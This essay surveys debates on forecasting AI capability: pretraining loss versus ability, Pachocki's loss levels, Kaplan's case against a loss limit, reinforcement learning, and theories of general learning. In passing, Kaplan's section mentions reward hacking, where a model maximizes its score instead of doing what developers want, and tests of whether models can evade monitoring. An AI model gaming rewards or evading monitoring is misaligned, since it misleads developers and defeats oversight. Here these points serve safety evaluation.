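Steady improvement on each token therefore looks sudden when only a perfect answer earns credit. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recount that the jumps in the GPT models' arithmetic disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also created apparent jumps in image models through their choice of scoring rule.

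An ability can still become useful quite suddenly, even if its score rises gradually. An accountant, for example, has no use for a total with four of its five digits right. The learning may also not have been gradual, even if the scores were. In Michaud and colleagues' artificial task, performance on individual subtasks jumped suddenly while the average improved smoothly. Similarly, researchers at Anthropic found in 2022 that small language models abruptly learned to continue patterns from earlier in a text, with only a small bump in the loss.

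Whether anyone can predict the jump matters more to a forecaster. If p rises along a smooth curve, a forecaster can estimate when it will pass 87%, where the model gets half of its five-token answers completely right. OpenAI made a forecast of this general kind before GPT-4 finished training, predicting its success rate on short programming problems from models that had used at most a thousandth of the computation. The predictions were accurate for most groups of problems, although OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems. It also reported a reasoning test on which larger models had been getting worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

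Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict from the loss. Suppose that in a larger model the probability of the right option rises from 20% to 30%, but the probability of the most tempting wrong option rises from 15% to 35%. The larger model predicts the right answer better, yet it now chooses the wrong one. To forecast the score, a researcher also has to know how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

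The best evidence for tracking loss comes from Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, who in 2024 compared models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Models with the same loss had similar test scores whatever their size. On some harder tests, including MMLU, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and this threshold remained under smoother scoring. But Du and colleagues trained all the models on the same mix of text and tested them before any reinforcement learning. They also found the threshold by training models past it rather than predicting it.

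### Pachocki's levels

In an essay that OpenAI published in November 2026, Pachocki applied the same idea to much stronger systems. He describes pretraining as building a compressor from a very large body of data. Developers then use prompts, further training on examples, or reinforcement learning to bring out abilities the compressor already has. On this view, most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, and the loss is the best single measure of them.

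| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | Making good use of written chains of reasoning |
| about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities", not specified |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the upgrade to 0.76. After the upgrade, the models began solving them one after another, including some that OpenAI's own mathematicians had thought about for a long time. Pachocki thinks pretraining research could change just as suddenly, perhaps as soon as 2027, because people in that field have also overlooked simple ideas for years.

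The loss may reach 0.70 soon. In the trend lines that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's figures, it fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. At the recent pace, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old pace.

Pachocki's forecast is therefore more precise than the strong scaling hypothesis was when Rushing and Gomez-Lavin examined it in 2024, because it gives a range of loss. But it doesn't name an ability, and Pachocki adds that OpenAI may not be testing for the right ones today. A model that reached 0.68 and seemed no different would be disappointing but wouldn't refute the forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, made a similar complaint about the earlier levels in a comment that thezvi quotes: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted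 which capabilities would fall where".

Pachocki has a theory that compression produces intelligence, but gets the figure of 0.68 to 0.70 by "extrapolating from recent progress", not from the theory. Earlier falls in the loss brought surprising abilities, so Pachocki expects the next fall to do the same. This is induction from a handful of cases, and Pachocki chose the ability for each level after seeing what the models could do. The cases are still some evidence, because if loss and ability were unrelated, it would be odd for the model with the lowest loss to be the one that started solving open problems.

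thezvi's main doubt about the mathematics is that everything else may have been improving at the same time, which would make the result less odd. A developer that trains a better base model is usually also improving its reinforcement learning and giving its models more time to work. To find out how much the lower loss contributed, OpenAI would have to give the old and new base models the same later training and test them on the same problems.

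Pachocki also expects each further reduction to matter more as the loss approaches its unknown floor. If the floor were 0.60, a drop from 0.99 to 0.93 would remove 15% of the loss above the floor, while an equal drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38%. Nobody has shown that ability rises with the percentage removed. The argument also makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders could interpret slower reductions in loss as a sign of larger gains in intelligence.

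### Tokenizers and a small test set

One doubt about the numbers themselves is that OpenAI's published losses may not allow for its change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose GPT-4 reads a file as 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.91, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has the same total loss but an average of 0.96, which looks worse only because each token contains more text.

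A tokenizer change like this could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, or exaggerate it if the new tokens were shorter. It matters less for comparisons among OpenAI's later models, which use the newer tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests that companies may need to report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total loss by the amount of text, so the number of tokens doesn't affect it.

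OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve, nearly flat for years and then steep, is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out. A small test set makes tiny differences unreliable, such as the one between 0.904 and 0.902. Chance is less likely to explain a fall from 0.91 to 0.76, especially when every model is predicting the same text. But some of the improvement on a fixed sample of one company's code may depend on something peculiar to that code, and testing on more of the same code wouldn't reveal this.

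PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a more basic objection from Google DeepMind researchers, who say a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. A model also lowers its loss by predicting writers' mistakes.

A measurement by Microsoft is a first step toward an independent test. Microsoft ran its own base model, MAI-2, on OpenAI's code test set with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If loss largely determines what later training can bring out, the two models should reach similar levels of ability after the same reinforcement learning. If one ended up far ahead, their pretraining must have differed in some important way that the loss on OpenAI's code doesn't measure.

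### Kaplan's reply

Writing for Anthropic on 4 December, Kaplan calls the loss an excellent research tool and notes that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it as a limit. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models better, and Kaplan replied with cases in which loss and ability don't track each other. The table uses the figures reported by Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and by IT之家. The scores are on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

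| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability score | Reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | No |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 | No |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 | Yes, optionally |

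Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so we can compare the Sonnets' losses with one another but not with those of OpenAI's models. The pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks, at least for the reasoning models. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1 on its own version of the index.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

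The table also offers some support for Pachocki. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had reasoning training, and the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher. GPT-4.5 and o3 differ in both base model and later training, so comparing them can't show that lower loss has no effect. Lower loss appears to help, and reinforcement learning appears able to help more.

The division is clearer when the results of different tests are compared. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it reported that the model correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 47% for o1, 38.2% for GPT-4o and 15% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. But on problems from a hard school mathematics contest, GPT-4.5 scored only 36.7%, while o3-mini scored 87.3%. A single capability score doesn't show this difference, and an index with more factual questions and less mathematics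 would have ranked GPT-4.5 higher.

The way researchers measure loss also explains some of the disagreement. In the loss test, a model has to give its probabilities for the next token immediately, but a reasoning model answering a question can first write several pages of working. Pachocki grants that this working greatly increases what models can do without reducing their loss.

Kaplan also objects to a limit on loss because companies could game the measure, and because they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize the score instead of doing what its developers want. Kaplan would rather combine a capability index, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results.

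### Whether reinforcement learning elicits or adds ability

Pachocki's view is consistent with every number in Kaplan's table. GPT-4 could already make good use of chains of reasoning, and Pachocki says this led OpenAI to train for the skill and build reasoning models. On this account, the ability came from pretraining, and reinforcement learning elicited it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. This is an experienced researcher's summary, not an experimental result.

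Alternatively, reinforcement learning may add new abilities. A model that practises thousands of programming problems may learn new methods, much as people do, and its loss on ordinary text needn't change.

Forecasts of progress depend on which account is right. If reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the base model already has, its gains will run out once developers have elicited most of them, and further progress will depend on lowering the loss. If it adds new abilities, progress could continue for a long time even if the loss stopped falling, and would be limited by the supply of good problems and reliable ways to mark the answers.

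Researchers can look for hidden ability by giving the base model many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set on each attempt, while a trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60% of the set and the base model solves about 1%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 92% at least once, while the trained model remains at 60%. In this example, training has made the model more reliable but has narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

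Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found this pattern in 2025. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given a few attempts, but their base models caught up and often overtook them when given many. This supports elicitation, although lucky guesses can inflate the base model's score. For example, if every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program guessing at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading some of the written reasoning, and they found valid solutions.

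Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia then trained a small model for much longer and on a wider variety of problems. It solved some problems that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. That supports the view that reinforcement learning can add ability, at least with enough training. But the starting model had already learned from the output of a stronger reasoning model, so it wasn't a plain base model. Both studies also used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so we can't infer much from either about the recent mathematical results.

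Saying that an ability was "already there" in a base model only means something if we also say how many attempts the model gets. A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so a base model could in principle produce any proof by luck. Suppose a particular proof takes 1,000 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%. The chance of writing the whole proof is about 1 in 10^46. If training raises the 90% to 99.9%, the chance becomes 37%. This could be described as an improvement at steps the model could almost do already, or as a new ability, since the model had no practical chance of writing the proof before. Most theorems have many possible proofs, which improves the odds but doesn't remove the problem.

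A more useful experiment would give several base models with different losses the same reinforcement learning, in increasing amounts. If elicitation is the main effect, each model's scores should level off, and the models with lower loss should level off higher. If the scores keep rising at a similar rate whatever the loss, reinforcement learning is adding ability. The researchers would have to give every model the same number of tokens for its answers, or they might mistake the effect of extra working time for that of better training. They should also test subjects that the reinforcement learning left out. A model that had gained access to its general knowledge should improve in many of those subjects, while one that had learned specific new skills should improve mostly in subjects close to its training.

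The public record only loosely resembles this experiment. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's finished models improved greatly, although the base models barely did. If a loss of about 0.9 put a ceiling on ability, that ceiling was much higher than GPT-4's performance suggested.

OpenAI's loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and the breakthroughs in mathematics came at a loss of 0.76. This fits elicitation if reinforcement learning had few abilities left to draw out until better pretraining supplied more. It fits equally well with reinforcement learning adding abilities, if a better base model learns new skills faster. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation, which would show how much of the fall came from scale. To separate elicitation from added ability, OpenAI would also need to publish how much reinforcement learning each model received and how its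 scores rose during that training.

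## The claim that a general learner at sufficient scale is enough

If reinforcement learning can add abilities that a model didn't get from text, then predicting text is only one way to produce abilities. The general learner thesis holds that, with enough computation and varied data, a simple learning method could become generally intelligent by learning to predict the next word, win a game or pass a test. This would explain why methods other than predicting text also work, so someone who gives up the prediction thesis can keep this one. Its best-known versions are in an essay by Richard Sutton, Branwen's essay on GPT-3, and a 2017 document by Amodei.

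### Sutton's four contests

Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation are the most effective in the end, "by a large margin".

He found the same pattern in four fields. Most chess researchers tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Vision researchers first wrote programs that looked for edges and simple solids, then dropped them for neural networks with few built-in assumptions.

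Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. With a fixed amount of computing power, a researcher can improve a program only by adding knowledge to it, and this works for a while. But much faster computers become available soon after a typical project ends, and methods that can use the extra power overtake those that can't.

The bitter lesson is therefore also an extrapolation, but across research programmes instead of models, and from much less data than a loss curve provides. If the four contests were independent and we knew nothing else, Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of wins and two to the number of trials, would give general methods a 5/6 chance of winning the next one. But the same fall in the price of computation affected all four, and Sutton picked them to illustrate the lesson. The winners also weren't purely general. Grandmasters helped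 to tune Deep Blue's evaluation of positions, and the networks that won in vision have a built-in assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture.

In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Sutton called the bitter lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that needn't apply to the next 70 years.

In the essay, Sutton also claims that the contents of minds are endlessly complex. He concludes that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or other agents, and should build in only methods that let a system discover such things for itself. This is a theory of cognition, but mostly a negative one. A researcher can use it to decide what to leave out of a program, but not to calculate how much computation would be enough.

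### Simple units and large brains

Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* makes the bolder claim that intelligence is "just" simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a very large scale. On this view, once researchers have a design that scales, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks at once.

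Branwen calls this the strong scaling hypothesis, which is confusing because Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use that name for the claim that new abilities appear as the loss falls. The two weak hypotheses differ even more. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's is about loss and computation. Branwen's, which the essay attributes to DeepMind in 2020, holds that researchers must find the right algorithm for each part of a mammal's brain, and that computation matters because it helps them search.

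Some of Branwen's evidence comes from biology. In 2012 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel described the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, because it has roughly 86 billion neurons, about as many as we would expect in a primate brain of its size. If people differ from chimpanzees mainly in having more neurons, then enlarging a general learner has already produced human intelligence once.

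Branwen's later essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, gives some reasons to doubt that size explains so much. Chimpanzees, whose brains are less than a third the size of ours, often seem to rival some people in ingenuity. Differences in brain size between people have a surprisingly small effect on intelligence, and ravens and parrots can do a great deal with very small brains. Brains also evolved for hundreds of millions of years before ours grew large, so today's networks may not be as good a starting point for scaling.

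The rest of the evidence comes from experiments. CoinRun is a video game with computer-generated levels. A program trained on hundreds of levels learned them one by one and got worse at others, but with thousands of levels it began to cope with ones it had never seen. GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Matthew Botvinick's team at DeepMind saw similar learning appear in networks of several designs. Botvinick thought it was bound to happen in any system that has a memory and learns by reinforcement on a series of related tasks.

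These experiments are good evidence that varied experience can produce general skill. But the tasks they covered were related to one another, and Branwen's hypothesis extends the result to everything a mind can do.

### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei told Patel in early 2026, in Patel's *Dario Amodei*, that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017 and named the Big Blob of Compute. It says that clever techniques matter very little compared with a few ingredients, of which he thought he had listed seven:

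1. The amount of computation.
2. The amount of data.
3. The quality of the data and how broad it is.
4. How long the training lasts.
5. An objective that can keep scaling.
6. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range.
7. Conditioning, which also helps to keep the calculations stable.

The document wasn't specifically about language models. Researchers were also scaling reinforcement learning in games at the time, and Amodei counts both predicting the next word and pursuing a goal as suitable objectives. He says that reinforcement learning now shows the same pattern as pretraining. On mathematics contests and many other tasks, each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. If going from 100 to 1,000 units of training raised a score from 40% to 55%, 10,000 units should raise it to 70%. The gains have to shrink before the score reaches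 100%, so this trend can't be extrapolated as far as a loss curve. Patel also pointed out that there was no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning.

Amodei expects broad training to matter in reinforcement learning as it did in pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly to other text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and, given a list of house sizes and prices, could continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression that nobody had taught it. Reinforcement learning began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and now covers many other tasks. Amodei thinks general skill will follow from this breadth too.

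This is a generalisation from experiments, and Amodei doesn't explain in detail why these ingredients should produce a mind. It is also in some tension with Kaplan's statement that better algorithms have dominated recent growth in capability. Amodei could answer that a better algorithm only gets more capability from the same amount of computation. Scale might then be enough in principle, but when anyone reached a sufficient scale would depend heavily on finding better algorithms.

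### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while reinforcement learning brought large gains. Anyone who expected progress to come from pretraining alone was partly wrong. A defender of the general learner thesis could still count this as a success, because a different training objective worked.

By Amodei's account, reinforcement learning was already part of the thesis in 2017, and in 2023 he publicly named it as what he would try if next-word prediction stalled. Defenders therefore don't seem to have added it afterwards as an excuse. Its success counts in his favour because it might have failed.

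The thesis still became harder to refute, because a plateau in pretraining is no longer evidence against it. If reinforcement learning stalls too, a defender can blame the objective again, or another ingredient on Amodei's list. Newell and Simon's claim that any large enough symbol system could become intelligent "with further organisation" could be defended in the same way.

Amodei is 90% confident that within ten years there will be "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for a vast number of AI systems as able as the best human experts. Apart from wars and other disruptions, his main doubt is whether skill at tasks that are easy to check will fully carry over to tasks that aren't. A computer can check code and many mathematical answers, but a novel or a plan for a mission to Mars is hard to check. If models kept improving at the first kind of task but stopped improving at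 the second, despite ever broader training, that would be strong evidence against the thesis.

Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that Amodei expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in multiple fields within two. The forecast about developers looks too early, since Claude was leading only about a quarter of Anthropic's own AI research and development in August. Amodei says an earlier forecast, that AI would write 90% of lines of code within three to six months, came true at Anthropic and some other places, though he calls that a very weak criterion.

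### LeCun and the physical world

LeCun also wants a general learner, but he thinks language models learn from the wrong material. His theory is that intelligence depends on a world model, which predicts what will happen next given the current state of the world and an imagined action. A system with such a model can compare several actions before choosing one. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his complaint that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their own actions.

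He backed this up with a calculation at Davos in January 2025, which appears in the transcript of the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or nearly 10^14 bytes. A person would need several hundred thousand years to read that much. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

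16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

Four years of looking at the world supply about as much raw data as almost all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

Branwen finds this kind of comparison unconvincing, because most of what reaches the eye is predictable. By LeCun's figures, someone who stares at a screen for an hour receives about seven gigabytes of data and may learn almost nothing from it. Blind people miss most of this data yet often reason normally, though LeCun says touch can supply a similar amount. Branwen adds that training on images had not much changed the scaling laws, and that robots had gained more from language models than language models had from robots. These points weaken the argument from byte counts more than LeCun's main claim, since a mind may need to observe the results of its actions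 without needing anything like 10^14 bytes of sensory data.

LeCun also said in January 2025 that language models were not capable of reasoning, complex planning, persistent memory or understanding the physical world. He was wrong about reasoning, as the models' new mathematical proofs show. He was probably wrong about planning too, since it's hard to see how a model could coordinate more than 1,000 agents for eight days without it. His doubts about memory and the physical world have held up better.

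He predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use a language model as the central component of an AI system. Three years remain, but so far the industry has moved in the opposite direction. He also said that human-level AI wouldn't arrive within two years. That period ends in a month, and he is very likely to be right, at least if "human-level" includes practical skill in the physical world.

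LeCun's criticism of language models varies in strength. In January 2026, according to Fortune, he held that they would never reach humanlike intelligence. In June, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he said better language models could be one path but called it "kind of a slow way". Someone who accepts only the weaker claim can still expect much progress from language models.

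LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build world models. The approach has had some success on a small scale. Transformer describes a robot that moved objects on command without having seen them before, using a model from LeCun's time at Meta. At Brown he said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human-level AI. He gave this estimate because AI has always turned out harder than people thought over the past 70 years. Like Sutton's argument, this is an extrapolation from history.

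### Sutton against language models

Sutton doesn't cite the bitter lesson as a reason to scale language models, though many people do. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and thinks animals acquire it from a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards. A squirrel tries something and sees what happens, and nobody shows it the correct way to move its muscles. Sutton thinks understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

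A language model, by contrast, learns what a person would say in a given situation. Sutton argues that it therefore has no goal in the world and no standard for the right thing to say. It also doesn't learn from surprises once people are using it, because its weights stay fixed.

Patel replied that a model trained to solve mathematical problems does seem to have a goal. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because its rules are known, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. Patel asked why a language model couldn't serve as the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton granted that nothing in principle prevents it, but said researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into that approach and lost to people with more scalable methods.

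The bitter lesson can therefore support opposite forecasts. Language models use enormous amounts of computation, like the winners of Sutton's four contests, but they also depend on human knowledge, like the losers. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview from 2026, Sutton accepts both descriptions. He thinks language models were a positive example of the lesson while there was more internet text to learn from, and could become a negative one as that text runs out. This is Goodman's puzzle again, since the record of past contests doesn't settle which description to base a forecast on. Reinforcement learning makes the choice harder, because a model that practises on problems learns partly from its own attempts.

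People still choose those problems. Sutton and Javed, who co-founded the company Oak Lab, think this is the real limit. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is so much more complex than any agent that no training set or simulation can cover it, so a system has to keep learning wherever it works, as a new employee learns what a particular client likes.

Amodei answers that models already learn well from their context, the text in front of them while they work. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, or some 83 hours of speech. That might cover the first few weeks of a job, but probably not the first year unless the system also keeps good notes. The alternative is to update the network itself after each experience, but this tends to destroy what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers this problem "totally curable". His method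 gives each connection its own learning speed, so that most barely change, and keeps adding new random units that can learn more.

Sutton gave no date in 2025 for when language models would be overtaken. In 2026 he hoped to have far better continual learning within a couple of years, and Javed thought a trillion-parameter mind running on 20 watts might be possible in five to ten years. It's too early to judge either forecast. Sutton defended Javed's by citing a hundredfold gain from hardware efficiency that doubles every 18 months, but at that rate the gain would take the full ten years, and five years would bring only a tenfold gain.

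### The cost of learning a skill

Sutskever questions how well models learn. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that the field was returning to research "just with big computers". He expected current methods to go some distance and then "peter out".

Sutskever thinks people have some principle of learning that models lack. Part of it may be a reliable value function, an internal sense of how well things are going. A teenage driver notices at once that the car is drifting, whereas a model in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning gets no signal until it has finished the task. He forecast that a system that learns as well as a person would arrive in 5 to 20 years, between 2030 and 2045. A year later, the current approach shows no sign of stalling, since the loss of OpenAI's models is falling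 faster than before. This is only mild evidence against him, because he didn't say when the stall would come.

François Chollet, then at Google, had proposed a similar idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Chollet distinguished this from skill itself, because a developer can produce skill at almost any task with enough data or hand-written rules. Roughly, his measure is how far the system had to generalise to reach a certain level of skill, divided by the prior knowledge and experience it used. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same score, but one needed 100 examples and the other 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

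Chollet thinks people start with a few innate concepts, such as objects, goals, numbers and simple geometry, and combine them to deal with new situations. "On the Measure of Intelligence" made no dated forecast, but Chollet published it with ARC, a set of visual puzzles on which reasoning models have since done well. A defender of the general learner thesis could also accept his definition of intelligence as efficient learning and reply that companies are selling skill. If so, scale may be enough for everything people want from AI even if it never produces an efficient learner.

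Children learn language from far less data than language models do. A child hears something like 100 million words by early adolescence, while a training set of 20 trillion tokens contains about 15 trillion words, or 150,000 times as many.

Amodei suggests that pretraining has to do some of what evolution did for the brain, as well as what learning does, because a network starts from random numbers and a brain doesn't. Sutskever accepts that evolution prepared us for seeing and moving, which our ancestors practised for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, which evolution can't have prepared us for, so he infers that we have better learning methods. The size of the genome supports this inference, because the genome can hold a good plan for a learner but not a trained network. Its three billion letters hold at most about 800 megabytes, far too little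 to specify each of the brain's connections, which Branwen loosely puts at the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters.

Another explanation is that children learn efficiently because they choose what to explore. Branwen objects that children often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times, and recalls spending weeks as a child making Mario jump into the first pit of a video game just to hear the sound effect.

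Networks don't look inefficient in narrow comparisons, which deepens the puzzle. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* cites experiments in which models learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a grammar book, and others that compared a network's vision with that of chicks raised in virtual reality. Branwen guesses that the brain is an enormous network that makes large adjustments from a few varied examples, while developers train smaller networks with small adjustments on vast amounts of text. Branwen rates this idea as unlikely, but if it's right, developers could close the gap with a different kind of scaling.

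Amodei thinks the gap is a puzzle but probably doesn't matter. For many skills that seems right, because a company pays for the training once and then copies the result. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's 200 million miles on the road took about 6.7 million hours, as much practice as 133,000 Florida teenagers need at 50 hours each. Each billion miles of simulation adds as much practice as another 667,000 teenagers need. Every new Waymo car starts with the resulting skill. Efficiency matters much more where examples are scarce, as with a rare disease or the habits of a single firm.

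### Marcus and variables

LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever believe that some general learner would be enough. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that a mind also needs symbolic structure. A person who understands "x equals x" can apply it to anything, because x is a variable that can stand for things the person has never encountered.

In one demonstration, Marcus trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, such as 0010 and 1010, which end in 0. The network learned to copy these, but when given 1111 it tended to answer 1110, because the last digit was never 1 in training. Most people would see that the rule is to copy. In 1999 Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old babies who had listened to patterns like "ga ti ga" could tell "wo fe wo" from "wo fe fe", though all the syllables were new. Marcus took this as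 evidence that babies learn abstract rules.

Language models learn to continue patterns from earlier in a text and can copy strings they have never seen, so they have largely overcome the copying problem. A believer in general learners can say that the models learned the variables in training, without anyone building them in. Marcus can point out that the best systems also write programs and use proof checkers, which are symbolic tools, so the hybrid he recommended is what works. Both have a point, but the models learned to use these tools, whereas in symbolic AI people wrote the rules by hand.

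In March 2024 Marcus predicted that the year would bring several models at the level of GPT-4 but no massive advance. That held until September, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. His most detailed forecast is a bet he offered Elon Musk in 2022, that by the end of 2029 AI would not manage three of these five things:

- explain what is going on in a film
- answer probing questions about a novel
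- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk didn't take the bet. With three years left, only the kitchen task looks clearly out of reach, so Marcus would probably lose, though people could dispute what counts as "bug-free".

### How long a new paradigm would take

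In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Alexander disputes the common conclusion that general intelligence must be far away if critics are right that language models can't reach it. He argues that the next paradigm may come soon.

Alexander applies Lindy's law to the time since the last discovery of the required size. If that discovery came T years ago, there is a 50% chance of another within T years and a 25% chance within T/3 years. Alexander calculates these odds for a change as big as the transformer and for one as big as deep learning. The table adds a smaller and a larger change from the same list of landmarks.

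| The change would be as big as | Years since then | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

The answer depends on how much of the present approach must be replaced. LeCun would keep deep learning but replace language models, which puts him near the second row. Marcus thinks an ingredient is missing, and the more it differs from anything in deep learning, the closer he is to the last row.

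The calculation has the usual weaknesses of Lindy's law. It also estimates only when the next big discovery will arrive, and general intelligence might need a different discovery or more than one. Still, the critics' own dates support Alexander and give no reason to put the matter off for decades. LeCun expected a new paradigm by 2030 at the latest, and Sutskever's range also begins in 2030.

Alexander also expects a new paradigm to catch up quickly. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computers now exist. If language models stop improving, Alexander thinks companies would spend a few months trying the ideas they already have, and progress would resume from where it stopped. Extrapolating from current scaling would then give the best forecast, even if language models never reach general intelligence.

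Javed gives a reason to doubt that it would go so smoothly. A new approach will almost certainly do worse than language models at first, and companies that depend on a product can't easily accept worse results while they wait for better ones. New companies can, and AMI Labs and Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence have raised billions of dollars between them, though that is much less than the leading developers spend. The switch to reasoning models in 2024 was quick, but developers could build those on top of the language models they already had. Javed expects Oak Lab's method would require training a new model from scratch.

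## What evidence would support a theory of cognition rather than a trend

Another year of steady improvement would be consistent with Alexander's forecast, Amodei's, and any line drawn through past scores, so it would tell us little about whose reasons are right. An observation supports one account over another only if it was likelier under the first. By Bayes' rule,

odds afterwards = odds before × P(observation if A is true) / P(observation if B is true)

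Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that scores are rising because models are learning how the things they read about work or because they are collecting more surface patterns. Next year's best score then lands on the trend line, which the forecaster had considered 80% likely under either explanation. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8, so the odds remain 1 to 1, and ten more years of such results would not change them.

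Suppose researchers rewrite familiar problems so that the usual answer is wrong, and the model still gets them right. If a model that has learned how things work had a 60% chance of doing this, and one that relies on surface patterns had a 20% chance, the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of the first explanation.

*Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a network that had learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. But rulers often appeared in the photographs of malignant lesions, and the network was partly relying on them. Testing it on photographs without rulers could have exposed this, but testing it on more photographs of the same kind couldn't, because a network that recognised rulers would do well on those too.

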